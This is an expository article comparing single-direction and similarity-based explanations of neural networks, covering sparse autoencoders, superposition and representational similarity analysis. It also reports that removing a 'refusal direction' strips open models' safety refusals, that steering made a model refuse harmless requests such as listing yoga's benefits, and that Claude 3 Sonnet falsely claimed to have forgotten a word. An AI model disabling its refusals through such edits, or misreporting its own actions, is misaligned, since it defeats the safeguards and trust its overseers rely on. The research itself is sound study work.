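# Individual features or second-order statistics: which units explain a neural network?

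## Activations, directions and pairwise statistics

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. It does this by analyzing activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) of that input. In a large language model, this vector has thousands of entries, and a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers describe activations in two broad ways. One is to pick out single directions in the space of activations and attach a meaning to each, such as "this text is in French". The other is to leave directions unnamed and record pairwise relationships, such as which inputs produce similar vectors or which coordinates rise and fall together. Both descriptions are drawn from the same numbers, so it is not obvious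 when they are competing accounts and when they express the same fact in different forms.

### A refused request

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked in the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 for the source of refusals, such as when a chat model won't explain how to make a bomb. They first compared how similar the activations were for different instructions. Harmful instructions that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless instructions that it accepted formed another. They then looked at harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these were closer to the cluster with the same harmfulness, whether or not the model refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens, they were closer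 to the cluster that got the same response.

One can therefore explain the refusal by the position of the request's activation, which lies among those of other refused requests. Zhao and colleagues also explained refusal by direction. They subtracted the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one and called the result the harmfulness direction. Adding this vector to the activations of harmless requests made the models refuse them. Adding a separate refusal direction, taken from the end of the prompt, also caused refusals, although the two vectors are close to perpendicular (the group reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2). To distinguish their effects, the group appended a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed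 the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

In this case the two explanations are almost the same arithmetic. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters and x for a new activation. Then

‖x − μ₀‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² = 2x·(μ₁ − μ₀) + a constant,

so asking which centre is nearer amounts to asking whether the projection of x on the harmfulness direction passes a threshold. With only two centres to compare, similarity and direction cannot disagree. They come apart when the similarity table covers a thousand requests and has structure that no single projection captures. They also come apart in what one can do with them. In a post about the work, Zhao and colleagues concede that the pattern at the end of the prompt would also appear if the model had simply misjudged how harmful the misfits were. The clusters could not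 settle that. The group relied for its answer on interventions, changes made to an activation during a forward pass to see what happens to the output.

### Features, superposition and probes

Suppose a researcher runs n inputs through a network and records the activation at one layer for each input, a vector of d numbers. These vectors are the rows of an n × d matrix X. A direction is a fixed vector w in the same d-dimensional space, and the projection of an activation x on it is the number x·w. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) instead uses "feature" for the geometric structure inside the network, but distinguishing the property from its direction is useful.

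The linear representation hypothesis connects them. In the form that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give it, an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature on that input:

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₖ(x)wₖ.

For all inputs at once, this becomes X ≈ ZDᵀ. The columns of D are the k directions, which form a dictionary, and Z is the n × k table of feature values. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is best represented this way, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. The success of probing and steering supports the weak version. Documented counterexamples include features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and the survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law.

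A space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the idea central to the field. Under Prieto and colleagues' definition, a set of features is in superposition if every feature overlaps at least one other and some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Finding neurons that respond to several features is not enough to show superposition, because rotating a set of perpendicular directions produces such neurons without any overlap.

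*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel. It explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear decoder explains half of the variance, however rare the features are.

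That result matters for linear probes, the most common tool in the field. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label. It learns a vector v and an offset c from labelled examples and thresholds v·x + c. If a probe does badly, a linear readout has failed to recover the feature, but the feature may still be present. A probe also needs someone to name the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses unlabelled activations. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few active entries, called latents, in a large dictionary of directions. A given latent may not match a feature that the network uses. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out, since dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

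### Four tables of pairs

The "geometry" or "correlation structure" of a representation can refer to any of four matrices. A made-up layer with two coordinates shows how they differ. Its dictionary has three unit-length directions: (1, 0) for "about cooking", (0, 1) for "phrased as a question" and (0.6, 0.8) for "harmful". The layer processes three requests. Request A has cooking and question each at strength 1, so its activation is (1, 1). Request B has cooking at 2 and question at 1, giving (2, 1). Request C has only harmful, at strength 5, giving (3, 4).

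| Matrix | Formula | Each entry compares | Needs | In the example (rows separated by semicolons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | X̃ᵀX̃ / n, where X̃ is X minus its column means | two coordinates | activations | 0.67, 1; 1, 2 |
| Gram matrix | XXᵀ | two inputs | activations | 2, 3, 7; 3, 5, 10; 7, 10, 25 |
| Direction-overlap matrix | DᵀD | the directions of two features | a dictionary | 1, 0, 0.6; 0, 1, 0.8; 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
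| Co-activation matrix | ZᵀZ | the values of two features across inputs | a dictionary and inputs | 5, 3, 0; 3, 2, 0; 0, 0, 25 |

Computing the covariance and Gram matrices requires only the activations. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) computes the covariance in three lines of code, which subtract the mean activation, multiply the centred matrix by its own transpose, and divide by the number of examples. The direction-overlap and co-activation matrices also require a choice of features, which the activations may not determine. For example, request C's activation, (3, 4), can also be written as 3 units of cooking plus 4 units of question. Without "harmful" in the dictionary, the two remaining directions still reconstruct all three activations exactly. The covariance and Gram matrices don't change, but the co-activation of cooking and question rises from 3 to 15.

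These objects are easy to confuse because papers use the same term for different ones. Shi and colleagues use "Gram matrix" for the overlaps between feature directions. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, uses it for both those overlaps and the table of similarities between examples. "Covariance" can refer to raw coordinates or feature values, depending on the paper. Prieto and colleagues define their feature covariance as the average of f fᵀ without subtracting a mean, so it is a co-activation matrix up to a factor of n.

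If X = ZDᵀ holds exactly, simple algebra ties the four together:

XXᵀ = Z(DᵀD)Zᵀ and XᵀX = D(ZᵀZ)Dᵀ.

Similarity between inputs therefore depends both on which features the inputs have and on how far the directions of those features overlap. Requests A and C have no feature in common, yet their inner product is 7, more than twice that of A and B, which have the same two features. This 7 comes entirely from overlap between feature directions (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8). Similarity also depends on preprocessing. Subtracting the mean activation, (2, 2), changes the inner product of A and B to 1 and that of A and C to −3, so the harmful request now stands apart.

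Overlap and co-activation are logically independent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and activations that are always proportional, even when the sparse autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which computes both matrices for sparse autoencoders, makes the related practical point that closely aligned directions are acceptable in a dictionary as long as their features do not co-activate. Both quantities do, however, affect the size of the reconstructed activations. Suvorikova and colleagues write the average squared length of a reconstruction (leaving out its constant offset) as the sum of each latent's average squared activation plus, for every pair, twice the product of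 their average co-activation and their overlap. A pair changes the total only if both factors are nonzero, which is not the case for any pair in the example.

Pairwise statistics don't logically determine a network's feature directions, but training can make the directions depend on them. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, correlated features sometimes merged into a single feature.

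### Two meanings of "second-order"

In statistics, the order of a moment is the number of variables multiplied together before averaging. A mean is therefore first-order, while a covariance is second-order because it averages products of two variables. The harmfulness direction is first-order because it is the difference between two means. All four matrices above are second-order, since each entry is a sum of products of pairs.

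Psychology and neuroscience use the phrase differently. The psychologists Shepard and Chipman proposed in 1970 that an internal representation need not resemble its object, but that the relations among representations should match the relations among their objects. For example, whatever represents squares in the mind doesn't have to be square itself, but it should have more in common with whatever represents rectangles than with whatever represents a flash of green light. This match is a "second-order isomorphism". *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) uses that term for the comparison central to representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two systems' tables of pairwise dissimilarities. In a brain-imaging study, *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex*, a "first-order" correlation compared the activity patterns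 for every two of 21 object conditions, giving a 21 × 21 table for each brain region. A "second-order" correlation then compared the 210 distinct pairs in that table with those in a table predicted by a model of shape or of meaning.

A table that is first-order to a neuroscientist can therefore be second-order to a statistician. *Representational models* gives the exact connection for Euclidean distance. Apart from a division by the number of measurement channels, the squared distance between the patterns for conditions i and k is Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢₖ + Gₖₖ, where G is the matrix of second moments. For requests A, B and C, the Gram matrix gives squared distances of 1 between A and B, 13 between A and C, and 10 between B and C. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which belongs to the same family as RSA, compares two centred Gram matrices and returns a score from 0 to 1. *Representational geometry* explains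 that such methods are attractive in practice because nobody has to work out which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit in a model. It is clearer to keep "second-order statistics" for products of pairs, and to call a comparison of whole tables by its method's name.

### What an explanation has to do

Whether a direction or a table explains a refusal depends on what one wants from the explanation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels:

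- **L1, representation.** Some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than a stated predictor that does not use the activation.
- **L2, accessibility.** A decoder of a stated kind, for instance a linear one, recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy.
- **L3, identification.** A method recovers the feature's direction itself from samples of activations, up to order, sign and scale.
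- **L4, functional substitution.** Replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact.
- **L5, causal deployment.** An intervention on the feature moves behaviour through the claimed pathway.
- **L6, mechanistic faithfulness.** The account predicts what would happen, inside the model and in its output, under changes that played no part in fitting it.

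A claim at one level does not necessarily imply the claims at lower levels or at the next level up. The cooking example satisfies L2 but not L3, because both dictionaries reconstruct the activations and the data do not favor either one. Similarly, a reconstruction can work as a substitute for an activation (L4) without reproducing the original computation (L6).

The clusters of refused and accepted requests support a claim at L1, and at L2 where they separate cleanly. The steering results and the appended question support one at L5 for the prompts tested. A claim at L3 is harder to support, because any two groups of activations with different means yield a difference vector, and computing that vector does not show that the network uses it as a unit.

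Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are even stricter in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability that uses refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If editing the activations changes the refusal rate, they may report that effect for the conditions tested, but may not claim that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Barez and colleagues add that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only structure that does so, since a model may represent refusal across many layers and components.

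Shi and colleagues wrote their levels for features, and pairwise statistics fit some levels better than others. A similarity table can be used for decoding, since we can guess from a new request's neighbours whether it is harmful, and for predicting how the model will respond. Identification at L3 is defined in terms of directions, so a table needs some other standard there. Intervention is difficult because it requires changing an actual activation, and a similarity table doesn't specify which vector to add. Zhao and colleagues got their vector by going back to the activations and subtracting one cluster's centre from the other's.

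## The case for individual directions

People who explain networks by directions think a unit of explanation should have a name and a value on a single input, and that a researcher should be able to change it and see what happens to the output. A direction w can meet this standard. A phrase such as "this text is in French" names it, the projection x·w gives its value on one activation x, and adding a multiple of w to x changes that value. An entry in a similarity table has no value on a single input because it compares two.

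*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) turned the standard into two claims to check for each named direction. The named concept should reliably be present in the text when the direction is active, and changing the direction's activation should change the output in a way that fits the name.

If someone already knows which concept to look for, a probe or a difference of means supplies a direction, but people can guess wrong about which concepts a network uses. A network trained on the board game Othello represented whether the piece on a square belonged to the player whose turn it was, while researchers had first assumed it would represent whether the piece was black or white. Templeton and colleagues cite this case as a reason to learn directions from the activations first and name them afterwards, as SAEs do.

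### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding. Training takes a large collection of activations from one layer and goes through five steps for each activation x:

1. **Encoder.** Each latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ and a bias bᵢ. The SAE computes eᵢ·x + bᵢ for every latent.
2. **Sparsity.** A function called ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which leaves the latent's activation fᵢ. In a top-k SAE, only the k largest results survive and the rest also become zero.
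3. **Decoder.** Each latent has a direction dᵢ. The SAE rebuilds the activation as x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where c is a constant vector.
4. **Loss.** The basic loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². SAEs without the top-k rule add an L1 penalty, λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …), which makes it costly to have many active latents.
5. **Update.** Gradient descent adjusts the encoder, decoder and constants to lower the loss, and the process repeats with new activations.

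The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because an SAE could otherwise make the penalty very small by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ very long. The L1 penalty is also known to cause shrinkage, meaning that the SAE's latent activations are systematically too small. The top-k rule limits the number of active latents directly, so it needs no penalty on the size of their activations.

The three made-up requests from the previous section show how this works, and one way it can go wrong. The dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for cooking, (0, 1) for question and (0.6, 0.8) for harmful. Suppose that the encoder vectors are (1, −0.75), (−1, 0) and (0, 1.25), with all constants at zero. Request B has the activation (2, 1). The encoder gives 1.25, −2 and 1.25, and ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The decoder then computes

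1.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1),

which is exactly right. The active latents sum to 2.5, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.25.

But request B was harmless, with cooking at strength 2 and question at strength 1. The code with those entries also rebuilds the activation exactly, but its entries sum to 3, so its loss is 0.30, which is higher than the loss of the code with a false "harmful" entry. Over all three requests, this encoder's activations sum to 9 and the true ones to 10. The question latent never fires, which makes it a "dead" latent. With a top-k rule and k = 2, the true and false codes for B would tie, since both have zero error. Three directions in two dimensions have to overlap heavily, and a layer with thousands of dimensions allows much smaller overlaps, but the example shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly with latents that don't match the features behind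 them.

Training produces latents that are numbered but not named. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to label them. The researcher gives a language model texts on which a latent is highly active and texts on which it is not, and the model proposes a concept that the first group shares. To score the label, a language model marks which texts contain the concept, and the researcher measures how well those marks agree with the latent's activations. In the case above, looking only at the strongest examples would give the harmful latent the right label, because its value is 5 on the harmful request C, but would miss its value of 1.25 on both harmless requests.

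### A dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet

By early 2024, SAEs had produced interpretable latents in small language models, but it was unclear whether they would work on large ones. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. Using an L1 penalty, they trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

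The obvious alternative to SAE latents was the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. The group compared a random subset of latents from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons. The group then had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, write explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and use them to predict activations on unseen text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents.

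Some latents responded to abstract properties. One was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. When the group held it at a high value while the model processed correct code, the model output a false error message. When they held it at a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on text about the bridge in many languages and also on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. When the group held this latent at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

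Labels were less accurate where activations were weak. For each of several latents, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text fitted the label in about 1,000 activations, on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations almost always fitted, while weaker ones often occurred on text about related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The group had more trouble measuring how often a latent stays inactive when its concept is present. This matters for safety because a monitor that misses cases is dangerous even if all its alarms are correct.

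The group also found latents related to insecure code, flattery, secrecy, scam emails and biological weapons. Raising the insecure-code latent made the model write a program with a memory error that attackers can exploit. The group also asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and the model replied that it had. Raising a latent for inner conflict made it reveal the word and say that it couldn't forget it. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a latent for deception is weak evidence that the model deceives, because a model needs some representation of lying to read a novel. They wrote that they had found latents that might plausibly be useful for safety but had not shown that any were.

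A latent's activity is also a poor guide to its importance. To answer a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model had to get from Bryant to California to Sacramento. Switching latents off one at a time showed that those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers mattered most to the answer. But the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent the 97th. Finding them required interventions, or a way to estimate the effects of interventions with less compute.

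Later researchers asked how much of this depended on the SAE having learned the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some parts frozen at random values. In one version the latents' directions stayed random. In another the encoder vectors did, and in a third each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These handicapped SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

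| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a unit vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. It can therefore align substantially with a real feature. Even so, the results weaken the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents there were easier to label than neurons, and many steered the model as their labels predicted. Neither finding establishes that the latents were the model's own units, because a partly random dictionary might have passed the same tests.

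Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions were known. They built the activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some directions much more frequent than others, as in real text. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the top-k design recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Templeton and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in Claude 3 Sonnet, where chemical elements common in text usually had their own latent and rare ones usually did not.

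### One direction for refusal

Directions can also be computed without a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues computed some by subtracting activations on a few negative examples from those on a few positive ones, but in most cases these failed to steer Claude 3 Sonnet. With more examples, this method produced the best-known result about a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at every layer and at several token positions, then picked the one that worked best on separate validation prompts.

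Removing this one component from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous. The models' other behaviour changed little. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal, and that the safety training of open models was brittle. The direction remains the clearest example of what proponents of this view hope to find, because it is a single vector with a name, a value on each prompt and a large, specific effect on an important behaviour.

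Later work confirmed the effect but complicated the explanation. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal, as the previous section described. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and others, who found cones of directions that all control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B the directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to perpendicular.

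Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The main difference was in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. If 11 unit vectors all had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, each would have a similarity of about 0.74 with their average. Adding any of them would therefore mostly add the same direction, which makes the shared effect less surprising. Consistent with this, an SAE had a core of latents active across many kinds of refusal and others specific to a topic or style.

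Removing a direction was more revealing than adding one. After Joad and colleagues removed the direction for harmful requests, models still refused roughly 30–50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal much more broadly. The single direction can therefore be used to control refusal, at least for harmful requests, but it doesn't describe everything the models represent about refusing.

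### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs find the units that a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, they first paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each.

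By this measure, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and with nine seeds, about 35% of a Pythia SAE's latents still appeared in no other. Many of these had accurate, readable labels, so they were not just noise. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs did, and larger dictionaries agreed less than smaller ones. The last result counts against the hope that scale will make SAEs converge on the true features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space and that there is no reason to treat its latents as a complete or universal list.

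One reply is that the instability comes from poor training choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports a consistency score of 0.80 for top-k SAEs trained on language-model activations with a suitable architecture. That score is the average similarity between matched latents, so it isn't directly comparable with a percentage of shared latents.

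Another reply is that the latents that change from one SAE to another are the ones that matter least. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent from one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than in Llama or Pythia, but the GPT-2 dictionaries were smaller, and the group compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio meant to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings.

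The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from seed to seed, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace each time, so they were not random either. Many different sets of directions can span the same subspace. This pattern would appear if part of what a network represents is inherently multi-dimensional, so that an SAE has to split it along arbitrary lines.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) disputes the claim that unstable latents are unimportant. In GPT-2, removing a single latent can raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 17%, and the most important latents are the least reproducible. The paper attributes this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that dominate the variance. SAEs trained from different seeds cover the main direction of this variance with different sets of latents. These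 values also inflate the usual measure of an SAE's success, the share of variance it explains. In Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the part that carries content. The two findings may be compatible, since Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents at random, and averaging could hide the effect of a few very influential ones. But we can no longer assume that an unstable latent is unimportant. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that SAEs can perform well on functional measures without having reproducible latents.

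### Is a complete catalogue possible?

Some of the enthusiasm for SAEs came from a more ambitious plan. *Toy Models of Superposition* raised the hope that researchers might "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With a full list, they could perhaps show that a model will never lie. This plan requires a strong feature hypothesis, which goes further than the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. Under the strong feature hypothesis, every variable in the network's computation has its own direction, and people can understand what each direction means in isolation.

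Critics of the strong hypothesis accept that many meaningful directions exist. One of their objections is that a variable can play a clear role in a computation without representing anything in the text. For example, if a variable counted how many times a step had run, its strongest activations would have nothing obvious in common. The usual labelling method would therefore classify it as uninterpretable, although anyone who understood the procedure would see its purpose at once.

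A deeper objection is that a system can know or pursue something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may prefer one move because a search through thousands of later positions gave it a higher score. The program stores that score, but it doesn't store the reason the move is good. Similarly, a model could behave deceptively through many small dispositions, without a direction for deception. Failing to find that direction in a catalogue would then give false reassurance.

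It is also unclear when a catalogue is complete. A network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, while a large enough SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination. In the extreme case, every input gets its own latent. For the three requests above, that would reduce the sum of activations to about 8.65, lower than either earlier code, but explain nothing. Templeton and colleagues observed splitting in a real model, where a single San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. They also found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name every borough. They estimated that finding a dedicated latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about a billion live latents.

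In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply to some of this, and to the problem of seeds. They question why a network should have one true decomposition. Biologists explain an animal through organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and nobody thinks that only one of these levels is real. On this view, a broad San Francisco latent and eleven narrow ones can both be correct, and the better choice is the one that gives better predictions and more useful interventions. This keeps directions as explanations but gives up the complete catalogue. It doesn't answer the chess objection, because choosing between decompositions doesn't help if the thing one is looking for has no explicit representation at any level.

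How much an incomplete list of latents matters depends on the claim. If a latent fires on insecure code and raising its activation makes the model write insecure code, the researcher has learned something about the model even if the list is incomplete. But an assurance that the model has no dangerous tendencies depends on the list being complete.

In the best recent defence of SAEs, Peng and colleagues make only the first kind of claim. They accept that simpler methods have often beaten SAEs at detecting and steering towards concepts known beforehand, but argue that SAEs are valuable when nobody knows which concept to look for. Their main example is work by Movva and others on why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. They used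 the labels as hypotheses, which held up statistically more often than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly. Peng and colleagues' other example is work by Lindsey and others, who used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. Interventions confirmed that the model had planned its rhyme.

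The faults described above matter less for this use. Once a latent has led researchers to a concept, they can label the headlines for that concept directly and check whether it predicts engagement, without using the latent again. A latent that misses half its cases can still lead to a true hypothesis, and an SAE with a different seed may lead to others. The frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues still raise doubt about whether training deserves the credit. Peng and colleagues report that picking dimensions straight from the headline representations worked less well than using an SAE, but they don't list a comparison with a partly random dictionary. If such a dictionary produced equally good hypotheses, the method would still be useful, but its success would not be evidence that training had found the right directions.

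## The case for similarity structure

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. People who explain networks by similarity find this unsurprising, because they regard the coordinates of activation space, and any directions in it, as arbitrary. On their view, what a state represents depends on which other states it resembles. An activation represents a dog because it is close to the activations for other dogs, further from those for wolves and much further from those for trucks. Linear algebra partly supports this view. If R is a rotation, multiplying every activation by R changes the coordinates but not the Gram matrix, since (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ. If the next layer starts with a matrix multiplication, its weights can undo the rotation, so the network's output stays the same.

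In some parts of a network, however, coordinates are not arbitrary. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if two networks solve a hard enough task without redundant units, and a linear map relates their activations at two adjacent layers, then their individual units must match as well. This is because a function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its input can change what the network computes. In transformers, the architecture behind large language models, the result applies inside each block but not to the residual stream, the running sum that passes from block to block. Studies of language models often take their activations from the residual stream, where the claim that coordinates are arbitrary is better supported.

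### Second-order isomorphism

Shepard and Chipman tested their idea of a second-order isomorphism, a match between two sets of relations, by asking people to judge how similar 15 American states were in shape. People judged all 105 pairs once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed. The result suggests that memory preserves how the shapes relate to one another.

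Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on this idea in *Representation Is Representation of Similarities* (1998). He proposed that the visual system has a few modules, each tuned to a reference shape, and represents a new shape by how strongly each module responds. The theory is closer to the case for directions than the paper's title suggests. If dot products measure similarity, the similarity of an activation x to a fixed reference r is x·r, a projection onto a direction.

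Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 so that neuroscientists could compare brain scans, recordings from single cells and computer models without matching their units. In a companion study, Kriegeskorte and others used RSA to compare human brain scans with recordings from monkeys' cells, based on responses to the same 92 images.

### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore

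Philosophers were meanwhile arguing about whether similarity could explain meaning. In the state-space semantics that Paul Churchland developed in the 1980s, a concept is a position in a space whose axes are the activity levels of neurons, and concepts with nearby positions have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that positions are comparable only in a space with shared dimensions. Two brains have different numbers of neurons with different connections, so it is unclear what it would mean for a position in one brain's space to be near a position in the other's. Matching the axes by what they stand for, such as pairing one brain's axis for redness with the other's, would assume the sameness of meaning that the theory was supposed to explain.

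Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) that shared axes are unnecessary. They trained small networks to categorize colours, using different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units. For each network, they measured the distances between the hidden activations for pairs of colours, then correlated these distances across networks. The networks had similar patterns of distances, although their axes could not be paired.

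This meets the demand for shared dimensions, but the experimenter still has to know that both networks received the same colours, so that the distance between two colours in one network can be compared with the distance between the same two in the other. The method also compares the two spaces only as wholes, so it doesn't establish that a particular state in one network means the same as a particular state in the other.

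### RSA and CKA step by step

RSA is essentially Laakso and Cottrell's procedure. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, apply it to language models as follows:

1. Run the same n inputs through networks A and B, and record one activation per input at a chosen layer of each.
2. In each network, compute the dissimilarity Dᵢⱼ of every pair of activations. They use one minus the Pearson correlation.
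3. List the n(n − 1)/2 dissimilarities of each network in the same order, leaving out each input's comparison with itself.
4. Correlate the two lists. They use Spearman's ρ, which compares ranks.

Take four inputs. Suppose that network A has two coordinates and gives cat (0, 0), dog (1, 0), car (0, 3) and truck (2, 4). Network B has three and gives cat (1, 1, 0), dog (1, 2, 1), car (3, 0, 0) and truck (4, 1, 2). No coordinate of A corresponds to one of B. With squared distance as the dissimilarity, the two lists are:

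| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| car–truck | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| cat–car | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| dog–car | 10 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| dog–truck | 17 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
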